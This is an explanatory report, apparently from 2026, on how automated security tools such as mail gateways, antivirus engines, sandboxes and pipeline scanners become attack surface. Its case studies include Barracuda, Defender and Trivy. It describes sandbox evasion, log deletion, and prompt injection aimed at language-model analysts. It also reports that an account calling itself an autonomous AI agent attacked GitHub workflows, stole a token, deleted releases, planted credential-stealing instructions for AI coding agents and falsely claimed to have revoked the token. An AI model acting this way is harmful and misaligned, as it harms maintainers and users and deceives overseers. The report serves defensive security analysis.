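# Automated security tools as targets for autonomous AI agents

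## How security tools come to be attack surface

Defensive automation is software that inspects, evaluates or blocks things for a defender without a person deciding each case. Antivirus is the most familiar kind, but organisations of any size now run many others because mail, files, code changes and log entries arrive in volumes that no staff could read. Most programs receive hostile input occasionally, whereas security tools are built to receive it, so an attacker can get a file to a malware scanner just by sending it.

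A system's attack surface is every point at which an outsider's input can reach it and affect what it does. The glossary of NIST, the American standards institute, also counts the points where an attacker could extract data. Security tools remove some attack surface and add some of their own. Ormandy (2015), a security researcher at Google, called antivirus "a vast and highly privileged attack surface" after finding flaws in Kaspersky's product that ranged from file scanning to browser integration. Ormandy's *Sophail*, a paper on the Sophos antivirus, traced the problem to the design of such products and concluded that their makers owe customers the highest standards of secure development.

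Attackers already target security tools. *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski et al., 2026), Google's review of 2025, counted 90 zero-days that attackers exploited that year. A zero-day is a flaw that someone exploits or publishes before the product's maker has a fix. Enterprise products accounted for 43 of the 90, and security and networking products for 21 of those 43. That last category includes both routers and security tools, so the share of the tools alone is unclear. Google also thinks its count for devices at the edge of a network is too low, since most such devices run no endpoint protection that could record an intrusion.

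### One attachment and the tools that open it

Suppose a stranger emails a developer at a software company to report a bug and offer a fix, attached as a compressed archive of source code.

The archive first reaches a mail gateway, which sits between the internet and the company's mail server and checks each message before delivery. Part of the gateway is a scanner, a program that examines files, code or software packages for malware or known flaws. The scanner has to unpack the archive and work out what each file inside is, and the stranger controls everything in it. The gateway typically has broad rights on its own machine and handles every employee's mail. It often also holds a credential (a password, key or token that proves to a system that its holder may do something), for instance to look up staff in the company directory.

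On 14 October, Cisco (2026) disclosed a flaw in the malware-protection feature of its Secure Email Gateway. By Cisco's description, the gateway mishandled attachments while checking them when its file reputation service was on, so the protection itself created the exposure. A crafted attachment could let an attacker without an account write files to the gateway and run commands as root, the user with full control of the machine. Attackers were already exploiting the flaw, according to eSecurity Planet's *Cisco Email Gateway Zero-Day Under Attack, Root Access at Risk* (2026). Gateways can also be attacked without an attachment. In the same month, attackers exploited Fortinet's FortiMail through web requests, according to The Hacker News' *Critical FortiMail Zero-Day Flaw Exploited in Attacks Allows Unauthenticated Arbitrary File Writes* (2026).

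In the example, the scanner recognises nothing and the gateway passes the archive to a malware-analysis sandbox. A sandbox is a closed environment in which untrusted code or an AI agent runs so that it cannot reach anything else. Yuceel (2022) of the security firm Picus explains that security products run suspicious code in a sandbox before letting it into the network, and record its techniques and traces so that other tools can detect it later. The stranger's code, which is run on purpose, may have every privilege inside the sandbox but should find no useful credentials there. The software that starts, watches and wipes the sandbox runs outside it and has power over the host machine. It also holds a key for sending the gateway its verdict, the judgement that the archive is safe or hostile.

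This time the verdict is "safe", so the message arrives. When the developer saves the archive, endpoint protection opens it again. Endpoint protection is antivirus and related software that watches a single computer, usually with the highest privileges. InfoGuard Labs, a Swiss research team, points out that Microsoft Defender, which comes with Windows, runs as SYSTEM, the operating system's own account, and unpacks many file formats. Code that took over such a process could read anything on the laptop, including saved passwords, session tokens and keys to the company's code. Not every bug allows a takeover, though. The bugs that InfoGuard Labs found in Defender's scanning engine could crash it, but none looked usable for running code. Three tools have now opened the archive before the developer has read any of the supposed fix.

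The developer adds the fix to the project, which starts the build pipeline, the automated steps that test, scan and publish software whenever its code changes. The pipeline checks for known flaws, leaked passwords and suspicious packages, and its tests run the new code. The pipeline may have only modest rights on the machine, but it needs a key to publish software, and customers install what it publishes under the company's name.

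All of these tools log their actions. Central log analysis collects the entries and searches them for patterns that no single tool's records would reveal. The stranger now controls only fragments of the entries, such as a file name or a subject line. The log system does not need to open the archive, but it holds records of much of what the company's machines do, and often credentials for fetching more records from cloud services. Attackers have good reason to keep entries from reaching it. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense, a research centre attached to the American non-profit MITRE, describes interference with log forwarding, central collection and tool updates.

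Another flaw in Cisco's gateway, patched in September 2026, illustrates why a separate copy of the logs is useful. A crafted email could give an attacker root with no action by the recipient (Zorz, 2026, *Cisco patches actively exploited email gateway zero-day (CVE-2026-76461)*). Cisco told customers to search the gateway's own mail logs for signs of an intrusion, but warned that an intruder with root could have deleted them. It therefore urged customers to compare them with network and firewall logs from outside the device. Cisco confirmed that attackers had exploited the flaw before the patch but did not describe the attacks or their extent (Kapko, 2026, *Cisco warns customers of actively exploited zero-day in email gateways*), and the number of victims is not public.

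A language-model analyst is a language model that reviews code, triages alerts or examines malware for a defender. OpenAI's Aardvark, for example, reviews code. *Grand Challenges in Agentic AI for Cyber Operations* (Dotterrer, Hauptman and colleagues, 2026) describes it as reading source code much as a human researcher would, checking changes for new flaws, confirming them in a sandbox and writing patches. When odd log entries raise an alert, such an analyst might read the entries along with a stranger's email and code, including the code's comments. The stranger wrote much of this text and may have included a prompt injection, which is text that the model follows as an instruction. The analyst has the privileges of the tools it may call, so if it can close alerts, cut off a laptop or approve code, it has access to credentials for doing so.

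### Evading, exploiting and subverting a tool

News reports about attacks on security tools often conflate evasion, exploitation and subversion, which need different fixes. In evasion, the tool works as designed but misses the attack. In exploitation, the attacker uses a flaw in the tool to run the attack inside it, with its privileges. In subversion, the attacker changes the tool's code or output, so that its verdicts or logs no longer reflect what it found.

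An attacker who targets a scanner may want a quite different result from it than one who tries to evade it. A group that attacked Barracuda mail gateways through a flaw made public in 2023 sent messages in poor grammar, some with unfilled placeholder text. Mandiant, a security firm owned by Google, judged that the group probably made the messages look like ordinary spam on purpose, so that filters would flag them or analysts would not investigate fully. An attacker trying to evade the filter would fail if it flagged the message, but this group lost little if the message never reached an inbox, because the attachment's target was the gateway itself.

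MITRE's ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques, now makes a similar distinction. On 28 April 2026 it split its Defense Evasion category in two (MITRE, *Updates*, 2026). One new category, *Stealth*, covers concealment that leaves defensive systems intact. The other, Defense Impairment, covers direct interference, such as stopping services, altering logs and faking displays to show a tool working normally. MITRE's *Exploitation for Defense Impairment* (2026) also places flaws in antivirus and firewalls in this category, because attackers often use them to weaken or disable protection.

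MITRE therefore has two classes where the definitions above give three. Exploitation should be a separate class because the attacker may not want to impair anything. An intruder with root access to a mail gateway can read the mail and leave the scanning working. Exploitation often precedes subversion. The September flaw in Cisco's gateway, for example, gave an attacker root access, which was enough to delete the logs.

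Malware that stays quiet inside a sandbox is a hard case because the hostile code does run inside the tool. MITRE's *Virtualization/Sandbox Evasion* (2019) lists 27 examples. Some versions of CozyCar exit if they detect a virtual machine or a known analysis sandbox. Raspberry Robin carries both a fake and a real payload, and delivers the real one only outside a virtual machine. Mini Shai-Hulud has a one-in-six chance of wiping a computer that fits its targeting, so most runs on such a machine show no wiping.

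This is still evasion. The code ran where the sandbox's designers meant it to run, gained no privileges outside and changed nothing in the sandbox's records. Those records may even be accurate, since the file did no harm during that run. The error comes when a person or program takes them as evidence that the file is harmless in every other run. It would be exploitation if the code escaped the sandbox and ran with the privileges of the software that manages it. MITRE lists the technique under both Stealth and Discovery, since the malware has to check its environment before it can hide its behaviour. A few examples fit less well. Bazar can flood a sandbox with pointless calls to overload the analysis, which is hard to reconcile with leaving the defence intact.

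Evasion, exploitation and subversion are categories of attack, so none of them fits a faulty update that crashes machines with no attacker involved, as in the CrowdStrike outage of 2024. Nobody evaded the tool or used a flaw to run code in it. The update did change the tool, which resembles subversion, but the maker was authorized to make that change and sent it through the usual channel. ATT&CK doesn't cover such an event either, because its entries describe adversary behavior. The accident still revealed a dependence that an attacker could use, since the machines accept what the maker sends and run it with high privileges. Classifying failures, including accidents, requires asking what the tool's design took for granted.

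### Five trust assumptions

A trust assumption is something a tool is designed to rely on without checking. The tools that handled the attachment relied on five of them.

- Inspecting a file is harmless: the gateway can unpack a stranger's archive without the archive affecting the gateway.
- The tool's own code is sound, and so are the updates and outside components that go into it.
- The sandbox holds, and nothing that runs inside it reaches anything outside.
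- Evidence is not an instruction: a sentence in a suspicious email informs the analyst and does not direct it.
- The verdict can be acted on, even by an automatic response, which is an action, such as deletion or isolation, that a tool takes on its own verdict.

Each of these can fail independently. Malware that stays quiet in a sandbox leaves the sandbox intact and makes only the verdict wrong. Cisco's October flaw did its damage during inspection, before any verdict mattered.

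### What makes an AI agent different from a script

The stranger in the example could be a person, a script or an AI agent. A script carries out steps fixed in advance. An AI agent is a language model that plans many steps and carries them out with tools, without approval for each one. Dotterrer and colleagues, of the US Army's cyber institute at West Point, use the term similarly, for systems driven by language models that can act without direct human oversight. They include systems that are only partly autonomous.

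*To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (Zhuo, Ding and colleagues, 2026) contrasts existing automated attack tools, which exploit known flaws by pre-programmed rules, with AI agents, which adapt to unfamiliar systems and find new routes of attack with little human guidance. Zhuo and colleagues argue that defenders should build attacking agents of their own, which gives them a reason to stress the threat, but one can accept the distinction without the proposal.

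A program can work without a human and still not be an agent in this sense. In 2016 DARPA, the American military's research agency, held the final of a contest between programs that found, exploited and patched flaws unaided. These programs were closer to very elaborate scripts than to agents. Dotterrer and colleagues point out that they handled only the file formats and types of flaw that the contest had defined in advance, and that their methods did not carry over to the variety of real software and networks.

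If a mail gateway returned an error for an attachment, a script would send the next attachment on its list or stop, whereas an agent can read the error, guess which product produced it, and change its plan.

The same definition covers agents that work for the defender. Aardvark is both an agent and a language-model analyst. A coding assistant that a company sets to work on its own software is also an agent, and its surroundings consist largely of security tools: the sandbox it runs in and the scanners that check what it writes.

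## Opening hostile files with high privileges

The mail gateway and the laptop's antivirus both opened the stranger's archive to check whether it was malicious. Inspecting a file can itself be harmful, because the program has to process bytes that the stranger chose, but both tools are designed on the assumption that it is safe.

### What a parser does

A parser is code that reads bytes and works out their structure from the rules of a file format. An archive, for instance, is a series of records. Each record starts with the length of a file's name, the size of its contents and the compression method, and the contents come after. The parser reads these values from the file and uses them to determine how much memory to set aside and where the next record starts.

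A malware scanner needs hundreds of parsers because malware can travel in almost any kind of file, including documents, installers, disk images and rarely used archive formats. Files can also be nested, such as a spreadsheet inside an archive inside an email. Because an attacker can rename a file, the scanner has to identify the format from the contents. It must also handle damaged files, because other programs may still open them. Malware authors often compress or scramble a program so that it unpacks itself only when it runs, and parsing alone may not reveal the hidden code. Many scanning engines therefore contain an emulator, which imitates a processor and runs the start of a suspicious program until that code appears.

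Programmers have traditionally written these engines in C and C++, which leave the programmer to check that data fits into the memory set aside for it. Suppose a record gives the length of a name as 20 bytes but 2,000 bytes follow. A careless parser sets aside room for 20, copies all 2,000, and overwrites whatever lay next in memory. Usually the program just crashes. But if the overwritten memory held the address of the program's next instruction, the sender of the file may be able to choose that instruction, which then runs with the scanner's privileges. Such memory errors are common in all software written in these languages. Matt Miller, a security engineer at Microsoft, said in 2019 that they made up about 70 percent of the flaws the company fixed each year.

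The victim does not have to click on anything. Endpoint protection examines a file when a program writes it to disk or opens it, and a mail program writes files whenever it fetches messages in the background. Training staff not to open strange attachments does not prevent this, because the security software opens them first.

### Project Zero's findings, 2015 to 2018

Ormandy belonged to Project Zero, a Google team that looks for zero-days in widely used software and reports them to the makers. In December 2015 he and a colleague, Natalie Silvanovich, described a flaw in appliances from the security company FireEye. The appliances copied files from the traffic on an organisation's internet connection and analysed them. One module took apart Java programs and, to undo a common method of disguising code, ran part of the suspicious program itself. An attacker could use this to take over the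 appliance with a specially prepared file. Emailing the file to someone in the organisation was enough, even if they never read the message, because the appliance analysed it in transit. FireEye released a temporary fix within hours and a full one within two days.

Ormandy's *How to Compromise the Enterprise Endpoint* followed in June 2016 and covered Symantec. The company used the same scanning engine in its business and Norton consumer products, so a flaw in the engine affected nearly all of them. On Windows, some of the unpacking code ran in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where a memory error gives an attacker even more control than in an ordinary program. Symantec also used open-source unpacking code that it had not updated for at least seven years. When Ormandy emailed the company an example of a flaw in a password-protected archive, the report went missing. According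 to Ormandy, Symantec's mail server had guessed the password, which antivirus companies conventionally use when they exchange samples, then opened the archive and crashed.

In May 2017, Ormandy and Silvanovich found a memory error in Microsoft's Malware Protection Engine, the scanning component of Defender, which then ran as SYSTEM without a sandbox. The error was in the interpreter that the engine used to evaluate suspicious scripts in JavaScript, a programming language used mainly on web pages. Microsoft released a fix within days. Rapid7's *Microsoft Malware Protection Engine Remote Code Execution Vulnerability (CVE-2017-8558)* (2017) describes another flaw from the following month, in which scanning a crafted file corrupted the engine's memory on 32-bit systems from Windows 7 to Windows 10. Ormandy had found it in the engine's emulator with a fuzzer, a program that feeds software large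 numbers of malformed inputs to make it crash. The fuzzer found the flaw so quickly that Ormandy suspected nobody had fuzzed the emulator before.

A year later Thomas Dullien, also of Project Zero, found that Microsoft had introduced a memory error when it adapted an old open-source unpacker for RAR archives. Tenable's *Microsoft Defends Windows Defender from Remote Code Execution* reported that the error affected Defender on every supported version of Windows, and it urged users to update quickly because the flaw was easy to exploit.

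The makers fixed all of these flaws, and public reports from the time describe no attacks that used them. The discoveries are evidence that skilled people could find such flaws in leading products with moderate effort, but they aren't evidence of how often criminals or spies did the same.

### ExifTool and VirusTotal

ExifTool is a free program that reads the descriptive data inside files, such as the camera model in a photograph or the author of a document. Malware analysts use it to describe samples, and many automated services include it for that reason. In 2021 the researcher William Bowling found that ExifTool could run text inside DjVu files, a format for scanned documents, as program code. ExifTool's maintainer released a fix that April. Attackers later used the flaw to attack GitLab servers, which manage software projects and ran ExifTool on uploaded images.

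VirusTotal, a Google service, accepts suspicious files from anyone and reports the verdicts of dozens of antivirus engines. In April 2022 the Israeli security firm CySource announced that its researchers had uploaded a specially crafted DjVu file in 2021 and gained control of more than 50 machines, which the firm described as VirusTotal's internal environment. VirusTotal's founder, Bernardo Quintero, replied that the machines all belonged to outside companies that take samples from the service and analyse them on their own systems, and that VirusTotal's own copy of ExifTool was not vulnerable.

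Quintero disputes who owned the machines, but not that the file took over computers used to examine malware. If Quintero is right about the ownership, one upload reached several companies because they all draw on the same supply of samples, and an attacker would not have needed to know their names. Services outside the security industry also open strangers' files automatically, such as Hugging Face's dataset workers, which are discussed later with sandboxes.

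### The Barracuda gateways

Researchers found the flaws described so far, and most were fixed before any known harm. The 2022 and 2023 attack on Barracuda's Email Security Gateway, a physical or virtual appliance, is the best-documented case of spies exploiting such a flaw at scale.

When an email carried a TAR archive, the gateway unpacked it to screen the contents. It passed the names of the files inside to the operating system as part of a command without checking them properly, so an attacker could write a file name that the system would treat as a further command. The intrusion took place during the security check, so it worked even if the gateway then classed the message as spam.

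Mandiant, which Barracuda hired to investigate, traced the first such emails to 10 October 2022. Barracuda noticed unusual traffic from its appliances more than seven months later, on 18 May 2023. It identified the flaw on 19 May and sent a patch to all appliances on 20 May. The attackers had meanwhile installed several hidden programs that let them return, some disguised as parts of Barracuda's software. They copied mail from selected accounts, and on some devices they searched for messages to and from Southeast Asian foreign ministries and research organisations in Taiwan and Hong Kong. Barracuda reported that about 5 percent of active appliances showed signs of compromise. Government bodies made up almost a third of the affected organisations that Mandiant identified.

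Mandiant named the group UNC4841 and judged with high confidence that it spied for China. The group's choice of targets supports that judgement. Mandiant also cited overlaps in infrastructure and code with groups it had already attributed to China, but outsiders can only partly check these overlaps.

In early June Barracuda told customers with compromised appliances to replace them, regardless of which patches they had installed, and offered the replacements free. This was unusual, as makers normally tell customers to install the update and perhaps wipe the device. The patch fixed the flaw but did not remove intruders who were already inside. An intruder with full control of an appliance can alter the parts that install updates and report on its health, so neither Barracuda nor its customers could rely on an appliance's report that it was clean. The group had also responded to the patch within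 days by changing its malware and adding new ways to stay on the machines.

Even replacing an appliance could leave a customer infected. In August 2023 Mandiant reported that the group had hidden malware in the stored configuration of a small number of high-value appliances, so a customer who copied the old settings to the new device would have copied the malware too. That month the FBI warned that it still saw active intrusions and considered the patches ineffective, whereas Barracuda and Mandiant had found no appliance newly compromised through the flaw since the patch. These statements are compatible if the FBI was seeing intruders who had got in before the patch.

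That December the group exploited another file-parsing flaw in the gateway's scanner, this time in an open-source component that read Excel spreadsheets. Barracuda pushed out a fix automatically.

### Defender's clean-up in 2026

Besides inspecting files, an antivirus product such as Defender has to delete, quarantine or repair those in which it detects malware, and it needs high privileges to do this anywhere on the machine. Most of the Defender flaws published in 2026 concern this kind of privileged work rather than the reading of hostile files.

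*Nightmare Eclipse Drops New Microsoft Defender Exploit After Revealing Identity* (Kovacs, 2026) identifies their publisher as Abdelhamid Naceri, a former employee of Microsoft Germany who used the name Nightmare Eclipse until September. Naceri releases working or partly working attack code without first warning the makers of the affected software. The security firm Cyderes attributes this to a grievance over how Microsoft treats people who report flaws, and counted 15 such releases between April and early September. Defender was the most frequent target, but *Nightmare Eclipse Drops CrowdStrike, Nvidia, Avast Zero-Day Exploits* (Arghire, 2026) reported code that gave SYSTEM privileges through products of those three companies, two of which sell endpoint protection.

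Nearly all of these are privilege escalations, which means the attacker must already be able to run programs on the machine as an ordinary user. Unlike with the flaws of 2017, an email alone would not be enough. A criminal who has tricked someone into running a malicious download could use one of these flaws to go from that person's limited rights to control of the whole computer.

RoguePlanet, ShieldBreak and ShieldCrash are a series of releases. In broad terms, an ordinary user gives Defender a file to process, then changes where the file path leads while Defender is working on it. Defender then acts, with SYSTEM privileges, on a different file from the one it examined. Its verdict on the original file may have been correct. The error is in assuming that the path still leads to the same place when Defender acts.

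Naceri published RoguePlanet in June. Cyderes says Microsoft fixed it on 8 July. TechSpot's *Microsoft's patch for a Windows Defender 0-day* (2026) also puts the fix about a week before that month's regular updates, so the 19 July date in SecurityWeek's *New ‘ShieldCrash’ Zero-Day Exploit Targets Microsoft Defender* (2026) looks like a mistake. ShieldBreak got around the RoguePlanet fix in August. iTnews' *Vengeful researcher drops ShieldBreak Windows zero-day on Patch Wednesday* (2026) reports that two independent researchers, Will Dormann and Kevin Beaumont, confirmed that it worked on the latest Windows 11. Microsoft fixed ShieldBreak in early September through an engine update that needed no action from users.

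ShieldCrash appeared on 8 September with the claim that this second fix was also incomplete. Naceri said it could read any file on the machine with SYSTEM privileges, and many reports repeated the claim. Security Affairs' *Chaotic Eclipse Released ShieldCrash, A PoC For Microsoft Defender Zero-Day* (2026) says that Naceri called the published code a basic version. Cyderes ran the code against three protected files on a machine with the September fix. Each time it produced an output file of exactly 2,505,480 bytes, although the three targets differed in size and were all much smaller. The output was a copy of an ordinary Windows component that the attack code had put in place earlier. A screenshot that Naceri had published as proof showed a file of about the same size.

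The released code did not do what Naceri said it did, at least in that test. Cyderes avoided calling Defender safe, because the attempt had reached Defender's clean-up stage and failed through a fault in the attack code rather than being stopped by any protection. Unfinished code can still become a threat, as BlueHammer showed. Naceri released it in April with faults, which other people repaired. CISA, the American government's cybersecurity agency, listed it as exploited on 23 April and confirmed on 30 June that ransomware groups were using it.

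Microsoft had not answered SecurityWeek's questions about ShieldCrash when the article appeared, and Cyderes found neither an advisory nor a fix. Ensar Seker of the security firm SOCRadar told SecurityWeek that successive bypasses suggest a redesign is needed rather than another narrow patch. That seems right for ShieldBreak, which two outsiders reproduced, but ShieldCrash supports the argument less than its publicity suggests.

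Another release, SignDrop, came out on 10 November. It exploits a flaw in a Windows logging system that many programs share, and it relies on Defender's high privileges. TechSpot's *New Windows zero-day turns Microsoft's own security fix into a path* (2026) explains that the attack gets Defender to open a prepared log, and Windows then uses Defender's rights to create a companion file that the attacker still controls. Dormann reproduced the attack, but only on the newest version of Windows 11 and only on machines set up more than 90 days earlier. Only one of Dormann's own computers met these conditions. Microsoft said that it had seen no attacks and that Defender already blocked SignDrop.

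Two other flaws from the first half of the year work differently. UnDefend makes Defender hang or crash, which leaves the machine without live protection. Xcitium's *Microsoft Defender Zero-Day Vulnerabilities Exploited in Active Attacks* lists it with RedSun, which uses planted links to misdirect the engine, and reports that Microsoft has patched both. Naceri was not responsible for the other flaw, which looks much more like those of 2017. STAR Labs' *Microsoft Defender* (2026) records it as a critical flaw from May that let an attacker run code in the engine over a network, with no account and no action by the user. Microsoft fixed it, and STAR Labs knew of no attack that used it. The entry rates the flaw as hard to exploit and does not give its cause. The engine most likely inspected a file incorrectly, since most of its work is reading what arrives from outside.

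### MailAssure

Mail Assure is a cloud service from the software company N-able that filters spam and malware for other organisations. Attackers broke into it in November 2026, as they had with Barracuda's mail filter, but this time the flaw was unrelated to mail. Like many filters, the service can connect to a customer's staff directory to learn which addresses exist, and administrators can test that connection. According to The Hacker News' *Hackers Exploit N-able MailAssure Flaw While AI Agents Exploit MONAI Label Zero-Day* (2026), someone with a valid login to the service's programming interface could misuse this test to make N-able's server contact other machines on its internal network and send them data.

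N-able detected the incident on 16 November. It told CRN, a trade publication, that the intrusion had been limited to one web server, where the intruder may have obtained credentials stored on the platform (Alspach, 2026, *N-able Discloses ‘Security Incident’ Impacting Cloud Email Security Services*). The company took the server offline, replaced its internal credentials and cancelled the tokens that customers' programs used to log in. Customers could not manage the service for several days, though N-able said that mail delivery and spam filtering continued. By 22 November it had fixed the flaw and restored access. CISA gave federal agencies until Thanksgiving to deal with the flaw (Greig, 2026, *CISA warns of exploited N-able bug as company restores email platform*), and N-able promised a full account of the cause within two weeks. So far, only N-able has said that the intrusion was limited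 to one server, though it has hired outside investigators to check.

The table shows which part of each product failed in 2026. The evidence of a remedy for BlueHammer is indirect. It is on CISA's list of exploited flaws, and CISA adds a flaw to that list only when users can take a clear step against it.

| Flaw | What failed | Fixed? |
|---|---|---|
| BlueHammer | Ordinary administration: Defender's update process | Remedy available by 23 April |
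| RedSun | Privileged file handling, through planted links | Yes |
| UnDefend | Availability: Defender hangs or crashes | Yes |
| Remote-code flaw of May | Probably file inspection | Yes |
| RoguePlanet | Privileged file handling, probably clean-up | Yes, in July |
| ShieldBreak | Privileged clean-up | Yes, in September |
| ShieldCrash | Privileged clean-up, if the claim holds | No fix announced when Cyderes reported |
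| SignDrop | Windows logging, with Defender's privileges | Not by 15 November |
| MailAssure | Ordinary administration: a directory connection test | Yes, by 22 November |

Inspection still fails in serious ways, as Cisco's October flaw shows, but a defender who worried only about hostile attachments would have missed most of the flaws listed here. High privileges make any mistake in the product more damaging, whether or not it is in a parser. They can also let an attacker turn automatic deletion against the machine's owner, a problem that belongs under automatic responses.

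### Remedies and what they cost

Google Chrome's developers follow a guideline called the Rule of 2. Code may have at most two of three properties: it handles untrusted input, it is written in a language that permits memory errors, and it runs with high privileges. Defender's engine had all three in 2017. A scanner has to handle untrusted input, but its makers can change its language or privileges and reduce the kinds of input it accepts.

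Running the scanning engine in its own sandbox, as if it were the suspicious program, reduces its privileges. An attacker who takes over a parser then controls a process that can do little except report a verdict. In August 2017 the security firm Trail of Bits built a demonstration that ran Defender's engine this way. Microsoft released an official version in October 2018, which users at first had to turn on, and said that no other complete antivirus product could run in a sandbox.

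Microsoft named speed as the main concern with sandboxing its antivirus. Antivirus often checks a file while another program waits to open it, so every exchange between the sandbox and the privileged part of the product adds to the delay. Microsoft's engineers put the riskiest work, such as unpacking archives, inside the sandbox and limited the number of exchanges. They also had both parts share one read-only copy of the detection data, because two copies would have used too much memory.

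Clean-up is harder to confine because it requires the privilege to delete files that an ordinary user cannot touch. The sandboxed part can only request the deletion, and a privileged part must carry it out. ShieldBreak attacked that privileged part, so a perfect sandbox around the parsers would not have stopped it. The clean-up code would be safer if it kept a handle to the exact file the scanner examined instead of looking the file up again by its path. After the CrowdStrike outage, Microsoft also began working with other vendors to move security products out of the Windows kernel. This limits crashes, but a product outside the kernel can still run as SYSTEM.

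Memory-safe languages, such as Rust, prevent a program from reading or writing outside the memory set aside for its data. ClamAV, an open-source scanner that Cisco maintains, gained parsers in Rust for two old archive formats, ALZ and LHA, in 2024. VirusTotal has gone further and rewritten YARA, a widely used tool that searches files for patterns typical of malware. Its developers report that the Rust version, YARA-X, is faster than the original on rules with complicated patterns, so memory safety need not make a scanner slower. The bigger obstacle is the labour of rewriting an old engine, which contains parsers written over decades, many with quirks that detection depends on. A rewritten parser that reads a damaged file slightly differently may miss malware that the old one caught.

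Switching to a memory-safe language would also have made no difference in several of the worst cases. ExifTool and the part of Barracuda's gateway that mishandled file names were already written in Perl, which prevents ordinary memory errors. Both went wrong by running text from a file as code. FireEye's module ran hostile code on purpose and failed to contain it. Sandboxing would have limited the damage in all three cases, which is a reason to choose it if a maker can adopt only one of these changes.

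The easiest remedy is to accept fewer formats. In March 2020 Avast switched off the JavaScript interpreter in its antivirus after Ormandy pointed out that it ran with SYSTEM privileges and no sandbox. Avast said its other layers of detection would compensate, but published no measurements. Removing a format can leave a larger gap in detection. In 2022 Microsoft began blocking macros, small programs inside Office documents, in files from the internet. Criminals responded by moving to disk images and then to files for OneNote, Microsoft's note-taking program. A scanner that could not read OneNote files let them through unexamined. ClamAV added a parser for them in 2024, with a setting to turn it off.

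A mail gateway can also refuse any format that it does not parse. The scanner then needs no parser for that format and nothing gets through unchecked, but the gateway also blocks harmless files, such as legitimate disk images, and someone has to deal with the customers who don't receive them.

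## Scanners inside software build pipelines

Barracuda's gateways and Microsoft's Defender failed because of their makers' mistakes, but an attacker who can change a security tool before it reaches users does not need to find a mistake. Users rarely notice the change because they trust the tool's code, updates and outside components when they install new versions. In March 2026 that trust proved misplaced for Trivy, a free scanner that Aqua Security maintains and thousands of organisations run in their build pipelines to check software for known flaws.

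### The credentials around a scanner

GitHub hosts much of the world's open-source software. A build pipeline there consists of workflows, which are files that list the steps to run after an event such as a proposed change. The steps are grouped into jobs, and each job runs on its own machine, usually a temporary one. Many steps are ready-made components called actions, which anyone can publish. A project can run the Trivy scanner by naming its action in a line or two.

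Some jobs need credentials to upload the finished software or start it in the company's cloud account. A scan can only block the upload if it runs first, and the simplest way to arrange this is to put both in one job. The scanner may not need the job's credentials, but a step can usually reach them. Burckhardt (2026), in *Trivy Under Attack Again*, explains that GitHub's own Linux machines give steps administrator rights without a password, so a hostile step can find secrets in the machine's memory. It can't take all of the project's secrets, because GitHub passes a job only those its workflow refers to.

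### Labels and fingerprints

A workflow also has to specify which version of an action to run. Many use a version label, such as 0.33.0, which points to one state of the code. Anyone with sufficient rights in the action's project can move the label to a different state. Every workflow that uses the label then runs the new code the next time it starts, even though nobody has edited the workflow.

The alternative to a label is a fingerprint, a long string of characters that the version-control software computes from the code and its history. Changing a single character of the code changes the fingerprint, so a workflow that names a fingerprint can only get that exact code. Developers call this pinning. Labels remain popular because people can read them, and because some projects deliberately move a label to deliver fixes.

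### The theft in February

Trivy's problems began with a workflow in its own project. Anyone can propose a change to an open-source project, and GitHub normally withholds the project's secrets when a workflow runs a stranger's code. This workflow ran strangers' code with a setting that made the secrets available. Robert dates it to October 2025 in *Trivy wiped out after a supply chain attack by an AI bot*. The security firm BoostSecurity, which scans public projects for such weaknesses, flagged the workflow on 29 November, according to the firm's *MegaGame10418*. The workflow stayed in use for another three months, and the firm's reports on the incident do not mention a warning to the maintainers.

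On 20 February 2026 someone opened a GitHub account called hackerbot-claw. Its profile described it as an "autonomous security research agent powered by claude-opus-4-5" and asked for donations in cryptocurrency. Sharma (2026), in *hackerbot-claw*, documented the account's attacks over the next ten days on seven projects, including ones from Microsoft and the monitoring company Datadog. Most of the attacks used a proposed change to make a workflow run the attacker's code, hidden in a script, a file name or a branch name. One instead tried to give instructions to an AI code reviewer, which refused to follow them.

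At Trivy, the attacker obtained a token belonging to aqua-bot, the service account that automated releases of Aqua's open-source software. BoostSecurity's *20 Days Later* reports that at least 33 workflows across Aqua's projects used this token, which had correspondingly wide rights. On 28 February the attacker used it to deface the project's front page. Shortly after midnight on 1 March, they deleted Trivy's past releases and replaced the project with an empty one. InfoQ's *AI-Powered Bot Compromises GitHub Actions Workflows Across Microsoft, DataDog, and CNCF Projects* puts the number of deleted releases at 178. Pipelines that downloaded Trivy from GitHub stopped working. The attacker had also published an altered version of Trivy's code editor extension, which contained instructions for AI coding agents on the developer's computer to collect credentials. It was available for about 34 hours.

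An account called MegaGame10418 probably stole the token first, although Sharma credits hackerbot-claw with the theft. At 00:18 UTC on 27 February, about 27 hours before hackerbot-claw's proposal, MegaGame10418 proposed a change that exploited the same workflow. BoostSecurity recovered the code and found that the address for receiving stolen data was last active nine minutes after the code was posted. The maintainers' logs, which Robert reproduces, record unauthorised use of the token from noon that day. The maintainers believe that the same attacker controlled both accounts, because the country, the software and the token matched.

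### How much hackerbot-claw did, and who ran it

Sharma's article gives three totals for successful attacks: at least four of the seven targets, five of seven, and at least six. BoostSecurity lists an eighth target, a second Datadog project. Most of the disagreement is over what counts as a breach. The evidence is firm for Trivy, for a popular list of software in the Go language, and for Akri, a cloud-computing project. Sharma inferred from unexplained pauses of more than two minutes in the logs that the attacker's code had also run in the Microsoft project and the first Datadog one. Datadog made emergency fixes within nine hours, which supports the inference. At RustPython, the machine started to process a hidden command but could not decode it, so the attacker's main program never ran.

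That makes three confirmed breaches and two likely ones, or six in total with RustPython. InfoQ counts five, including RustPython, so it must have left out one of the others.

The evidence that hackerbot-claw was autonomous is weaker still, since it consists mainly of the account's description of itself. The account's files described a catalogue of 47 patterns of weakness, which it said it searched for, checked and exploited without help. BoostSecurity states that the attacker used an AI agent called OpenClaw, but does not explain how it knows. The attacks are at least compatible with an agent, because they were adapted to each project's workflows and the attacker corrected earlier failures when trying to break into the Go list, succeeding on the fifth and sixth attempts. An ordinary script would not do that, but a person could have, with or without help from a language model, as the six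 attempts took 18 hours.

The account's own statements are also unreliable. Its message on Trivy's front page said it had revoked the stolen token to keep the project safe. Robert points out that the bot's claim is the only evidence of this, and about 20 hours later someone used the compromised access to delete the releases. If the maintainers are right about MegaGame10418, the preparations also began before the supposedly autonomous account existed. BoostSecurity traced MegaGame10418 to an attack in January on a test project of the software company New Relic. An AI agent probably did some of the work, but the public record does not show how much a person chose or directed.

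### Credentials that stayed valid

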